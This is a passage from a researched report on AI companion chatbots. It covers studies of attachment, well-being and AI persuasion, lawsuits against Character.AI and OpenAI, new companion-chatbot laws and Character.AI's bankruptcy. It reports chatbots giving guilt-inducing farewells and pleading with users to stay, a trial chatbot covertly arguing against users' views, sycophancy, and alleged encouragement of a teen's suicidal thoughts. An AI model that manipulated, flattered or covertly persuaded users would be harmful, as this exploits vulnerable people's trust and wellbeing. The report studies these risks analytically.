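Surveys of people who already use companions show worse results. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot. Those who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily or confided in it a lot.

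This survey can't show whether using a chatbot made these people unhappy. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to come for companionship, so they may have been unhappy before they started using the chatbot. Time on the app also doesn't explain the result by itself, because more intensive use went with higher well-being across all users.

Studies that follow people over time give somewhat better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship on Character.AI predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This fits the fear that chatbots displace friends, but depression or bereavement could also have made people withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot at the same time.

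*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. People may find comfort in a chatbot yet stay lonely because it satisfies the wish for closeness in the moment without changing the rest of their social life. The survey can't show whether the bond caused these differences. It also suggests that people can form a close bond with an AI without believing it has a mind, so reminding them that it is only a machine may do little to weaken the bond.

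The same person can feel both effects. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper on the same 16 young adults with AI partners, reports that participants felt better, had fewer symptoms of mental illness and learned social skills. Some became more confident about waiting for a human partner who would treat them well. But participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit and said it had made them less interested in dating people. Four of the 16 suggested that their companion might one day reach them outside the digital world, perhaps in the afterlife. The findings rest on participants' own accounts of what changed them, and the study had no comparison group.

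A long trial comparing people who use a companion with people who use no AI would settle the question. De Freitas points out that even the strongest studies of whether companions replace human company have lacked a group without AI. For now, there is good evidence of short-term relief but not of a lasting benefit. Serious harm to heavy users is plausible, but nobody has measured how common it is.

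### Are attached users easier to persuade?

AI can persuade strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and leading models from several companies (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first, people discussed a UK policy, typically for 14 minutes. The AI moved their views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8. In another, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

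The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

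This is some evidence against Harris and Raskin's expectation that AI would influence people through intimacy. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade with information, so they didn't test persuasion through affection. Each participant also talked to a stranger without knowing whether it was human, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. The effect also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's 13-point shift had fallen to about 2 points.

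Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to the scenario in the talk, because people used the same chatbot for weeks. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

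That result is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into everyday help, but less informative about companions. The experiment varied how the chatbot argued, not how close people felt to it, and people may not form a bond with an assistant in eight weeks. A companion would also probably have the most influence over personal decisions, such as whether to buy an upgrade, leave a partner or stop seeing a friend, rather than over views on economic policy.

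Attachment may make users easier to influence. De Freitas argues that a chatbot that acts hurt appeals to users' instinct to give care as well as their need to receive it, so leaving means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. If this is right, the guilt-inducing farewells that worked only modestly on newcomers should work better on attached users, but this is still a prediction. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also raise the possibility that attachment makes people more open to harmful suggestions. They are studying court documents and building simulated users to find out how such relationships develop.

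Kirk and colleagues have collected data for a more direct test. Each week, their participants also talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers can check whether the relationship-seeking versions were more persuasive, and whether any such advantage grew as people became more attached. They have left those results for a separate paper.

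## How have courts, regulators and companies responded?

In March 2023, Harris told an audience that what Replika was doing was not illegal. Five weeks earlier, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had used existing law to order the app to suspend its service in the country. The order cited specific risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

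The Garante later found that Luka, the American company that runs Replika, had no age check at the time of the order, although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka had also not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. In April 2025 the regulator fined the company €5 million. According to the Garante's press release, *Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot “Replika”* (2025), Replika's newer age checks were still deficient, a second inquiry would examine how Luka trained its model, and an appeal was pending.

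According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, Luka broke rules on lawful processing, transparency and data protection by design. None of these rules concerns emotional attachment, so Luka could comply with all of them and still sell adults a chatbot that pleads with them to stay.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American plaintiffs have focused more directly on users' emotional attachment to chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The suit alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).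 In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to specific design features, including a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Garcia relied on product liability, the law that holds manufacturers responsible for defective designs. Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. The free-speech group FIRE points out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that courts had for decades rejected suits over other media on the same principle.

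Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. But she found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". Futurism reported that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

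The ruling therefore left the constitutional question open. FIRE called the ruling's First Amendment analysis cursory, and the law professor Eric Goldman warned that such suits might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*), though he also thought early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. The line between design and expression is especially hard to draw for a chatbot. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but a goodbye that makes the user feel guilty consists entirely of words, even though it is also a design feature if a company trained the chatbot to produce it.

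The Center for Humane Technology publicly backed Garcia. Its policy director, Camille Carlton, issued a statement alongside Garcia's co-counsel, Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, and called the ruling "a tidal shift" for AI developers. The statement, *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, emphasizes the court's view that AI systems can be products but says little about how provisional the ruling on speech was.

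In January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence, the defendants agreed "in principle" to settle with several families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The agreements covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available, according to ABC 17 News. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). A settlement can make a company more careful, but it does not legally bind its competitors.

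### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. It alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o with features intended to foster psychological dependency. The Raines also say OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI has denied responsibility. On the day of the filing, it published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

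The public evidence on GPT-4o, including OpenAI's account of the model's sycophancy, doesn't yet establish the allegation that the company intended to make users dependent. A product liability claim may not require proof of that intent, however. A plaintiff can argue instead that the design was unreasonably dangerous or that the company should have warned about it.

The California lawsuits against OpenAI are far from a verdict. Early in 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the new judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership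 team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). These steps were all procedural and left open whether ChatGPT's replies are protected speech.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states are making an argument very close to Harris and Raskin's theory under existing law. But a company can correct a misleading safety claim by making a more modest one, so the states might win without changing the chatbot's design.

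### What the new laws require

Legislators have tried four approaches: telling users they are talking to a machine and reminding them to take breaks, requiring a plan for users in crisis, keeping minors out, and restricting emotional dependence itself. The table compares two state laws, one federal bill and China's rules.

| Measure | Disclosure and breaks | Users in crisis | Minors | Emotional dependence |
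|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (signed October 2025) | Disclosure if users could mistake the chatbot for a person; break reminders every three hours for known minors | Suicide-prevention protocol | Limits on sexual content | No direct limit |
| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | Reminder at the start and every three hours that the companion is not human | Protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help | No special rules | No direct limit |
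| GUARD Act (Senate bill, as introduced in October 2025) | Reminder at the start and every 30 minutes | Criminal penalties for chatbots that encourage suicide | Ban on companions, enforced by age checks | No limit for adults |
| China's rules (in force since July 2026) | Reminder after two hours of continuous use, in the December 2025 draft | Company must warn an emergency contact | Ban on relationships with AI | Main target |

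Telling users that they are talking to an AI addresses a symptom, and probably not the most important one. *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2025) argues that people may know they are talking to code without feeling any less attached. It quotes a Reddit user with an AI companion: "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her". The survey by Sahandi and Banks suggested the same thing. Break reminders could shorten very long sessions, but participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew more attached on five to ten minutes a day, which is too little to trigger a three-hour reminder.

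Crisis protocols also don't change companies' incentive to compete for emotional closeness. They may still be the most valuable of these measures for the people at greatest risk, and they don't require anyone to decide how much affection for a chatbot is too much.

California came close to regulating the incentive to build emotional attachment. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The final law lets injured users sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. This makes it more expensive for companies to neglect the protocols the law requires, but not to build attachment.

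A second California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain things, such as put engagement ahead of safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that the state could not prepare young people for a future full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". A ban on serving minors removes the incentive to compete for their affection, but it has no effect on competition for adults.

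### China's limits on dependence

China's rules are the only ones aimed mainly at emotional dependence. The draft its internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. It also prohibited obstructing users who wanted to leave, which seems to cover the clingy replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps.

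A ban on design goals applies to companies that set out to build attachment. It does not address the weaker version of the claim well, because a company whose model became clingy as a by-product of training can truthfully say that dependence was never its goal. A regulator could instead measure how the chatbot behaves, as Kirk and colleagues did, regardless of what the company intended.

China's motives also differ from those of American legislators. One of the government's main worries is the falling birth rate, according to *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Dupré, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal and The Economist. Officials fear that people who fall in love with chatbots will not marry and have children. A government that respects its citizens' choices about marriage could adopt the rule about letting people leave, but not for that reason.

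### What regulators know about the business

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Snap, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The commission used a power that lets it compel answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could support later cases or rules, but the inquiry itself doesn't require any company to change its product.

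That information could be more useful than another reminder. Much of the disagreement about the race to intimacy is about what companies measure and reward internally, which outsiders mostly have to infer from how the finished chatbot behaves.

By August 2026, Congress was considering several bills on chatbots and state legislators had introduced nearly 100, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced one of the federal bills, the CHATBOT Act, in April. It would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and push notifications. This would give them some control over features that companies use to bring children back, but only if parents use the settings.

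### The case against these laws

Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and violence show a clear need for effective rules on children's safety, but objects to the rules being proposed. Ambrose argues that legislators are repeating a moral panic about social media, and that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of laws that is expensive to follow and protects few children. Ambrose also opposes age checks for all users, bans for all minors, mandatory time limits, the "addiction" narrative and what the report calls scapegoating sycophancy.

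The case against age checks is strong, because to keep out a 15-year-old a company has to check every adult's age too, and a companion app already holds unusually private information about its users. Ambrose would instead have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, so that apps can respond to the mark without collecting more information. In their Stanford report, Linthicum and colleagues also prefer device-level checks, but acknowledge that no trusted third-party system exists to do them at scale.

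Ambrose is less persuasive on sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update over it, so legislators have reason to worry. Ambrose's warning about "addiction" has more support, because the trial by Kirk and colleagues found no average harm to adults. But the trial provides little evidence about children, who are the subject of most of the bills.

The main objection to restricting companion chatbots for adults is that it is paternalistic. Someone who has weighed the alternatives and prefers an evening with a chatbot may reasonably resent a law that treats that preference as an illness. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic roleplay and how much intimacy a companion should be allowed to foster.

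Supporters of regulation can answer that a rule can restrict a company's conduct without limiting users' choices, and that adults lose nothing of value if chatbots may no longer beg them to stay. The Bennett School article argues more broadly that developers should meet human standards when their products perform human roles. The developer of an AI that offers therapy would then have to follow the rules for therapists, and the developer of one that interacts emotionally with children would have a caregiver's duty of care. This principle is harder to apply to friendship or romance, which require no licence and where the law tolerates a good deal of manipulation.

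The supporters' best reply to those who prefer voluntary standards comes from Character.AI.

### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 the following month, though no American law required this. It was the most drastic step any large companion company had taken, and it meant losing part of the company's audience.

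There is little evidence that the company's limits on minors worked. A year later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that the limits were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General. In November 2026, more than 2.1 million of the company's American accounts still belonged to minors. That figure is for accounts rather than active users, so it doesn't show how many teenagers got around the limits, moved to another chatbot or were better off without one.

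Character.AI, one of the leading competitors in the race, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported that, according to the company's own filings, legal costs only contributed and the business was unsustainable even without them. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million, according to figures from Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026.

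The bankruptcy also led to a planned auction of users' chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Some of the chats were about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the sale included the risk scores that the company had assigned to users it had flagged. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected, citing the privacy policy's statement to users: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). They said the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said nothing would stop the buyer from selling the chats again (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

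On 2 December Character.ai announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed less than three weeks earlier. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied selling to a data buyer and said that the purchaser would keep the service running. The accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. The price works out at about $1.70 for each adult American account, and it also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. This buyer, at least, offered little for millions of people's attachment to their characters. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.
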